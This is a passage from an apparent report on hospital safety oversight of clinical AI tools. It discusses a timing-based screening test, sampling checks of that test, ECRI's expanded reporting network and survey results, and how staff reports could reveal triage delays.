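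The test compares times instead of adding up a score because a good answer to one question should not cancel out a dangerous answer to another. It can also give different results for the same tool in different hospitals, which a legal class based on the tool's purpose usually cannot do.

Its main weakness is that people may guess too optimistically. Before the 2014 outage, Intrado's engineers would probably have said that an alarm would sound at once and that the second hub would take over within minutes, so the counter would have passed. An estimate of switching time should therefore count only if staff have practised the switch in the past year. People who depend on the program's output should also answer the questions, since its owner is likely to consider it minor.

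A hospital could check the test by fully analysing ten randomly chosen programs that passed. If one in ten of the programs that passed should have failed, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. A single sample with no errors would therefore be weak evidence that the test works, so the hospital would have to repeat the check each year.

### What incident reports add

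Staff reports can reveal hazards that no analyst thought of. In August 2026 the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Health care otherwise has no central system for tracking incorrect AI outputs or how often they reach patients.

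ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure, though the article is inconsistent about which of the two questions this refers to. The survey does not give an error rate because the percentages are of leaders rather than AI outputs, but it suggests that many hospitals do not know how often their AI tools are wrong.

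Pooling reports helps most when hospitals share a supplier. In the earlier example of 1,000 clinics with the same sorting tool, an update caused one extra missed patient per clinic each month, which no single clinic would have found unusual. If staff reported only one in twenty of the extra cases, a national network would receive about 50 similar reports a month about one product.

ECRI's call covers any incident in which an AI tool introduced clinical risk, so it can include delays, but staff will probably report few of them. The AI tools that the surveyed leaders most often encountered were note-writing programs, decision support and chatbots, whose mistakes are often easier to see than a wrong label. A specialist realises that the patient was urgent only after three months, and in a hospital where everyone waits that long, the backlog is the obvious explanation. When a patient waits longer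 because the tool correctly moved others ahead, there is no incorrect output to report.

A hospital could make these cases easier to find by changing what prompts a report. Whenever a specialist sees a patient who should have come sooner, the specialist would record the tool's label and how many days the patient waited, without having to decide whether AI was to blame. With five mislabelled patients a month, this would take a few minutes. The people who run the tool would also learn which of its labels were wrong, which is the information missing from the control diagram.
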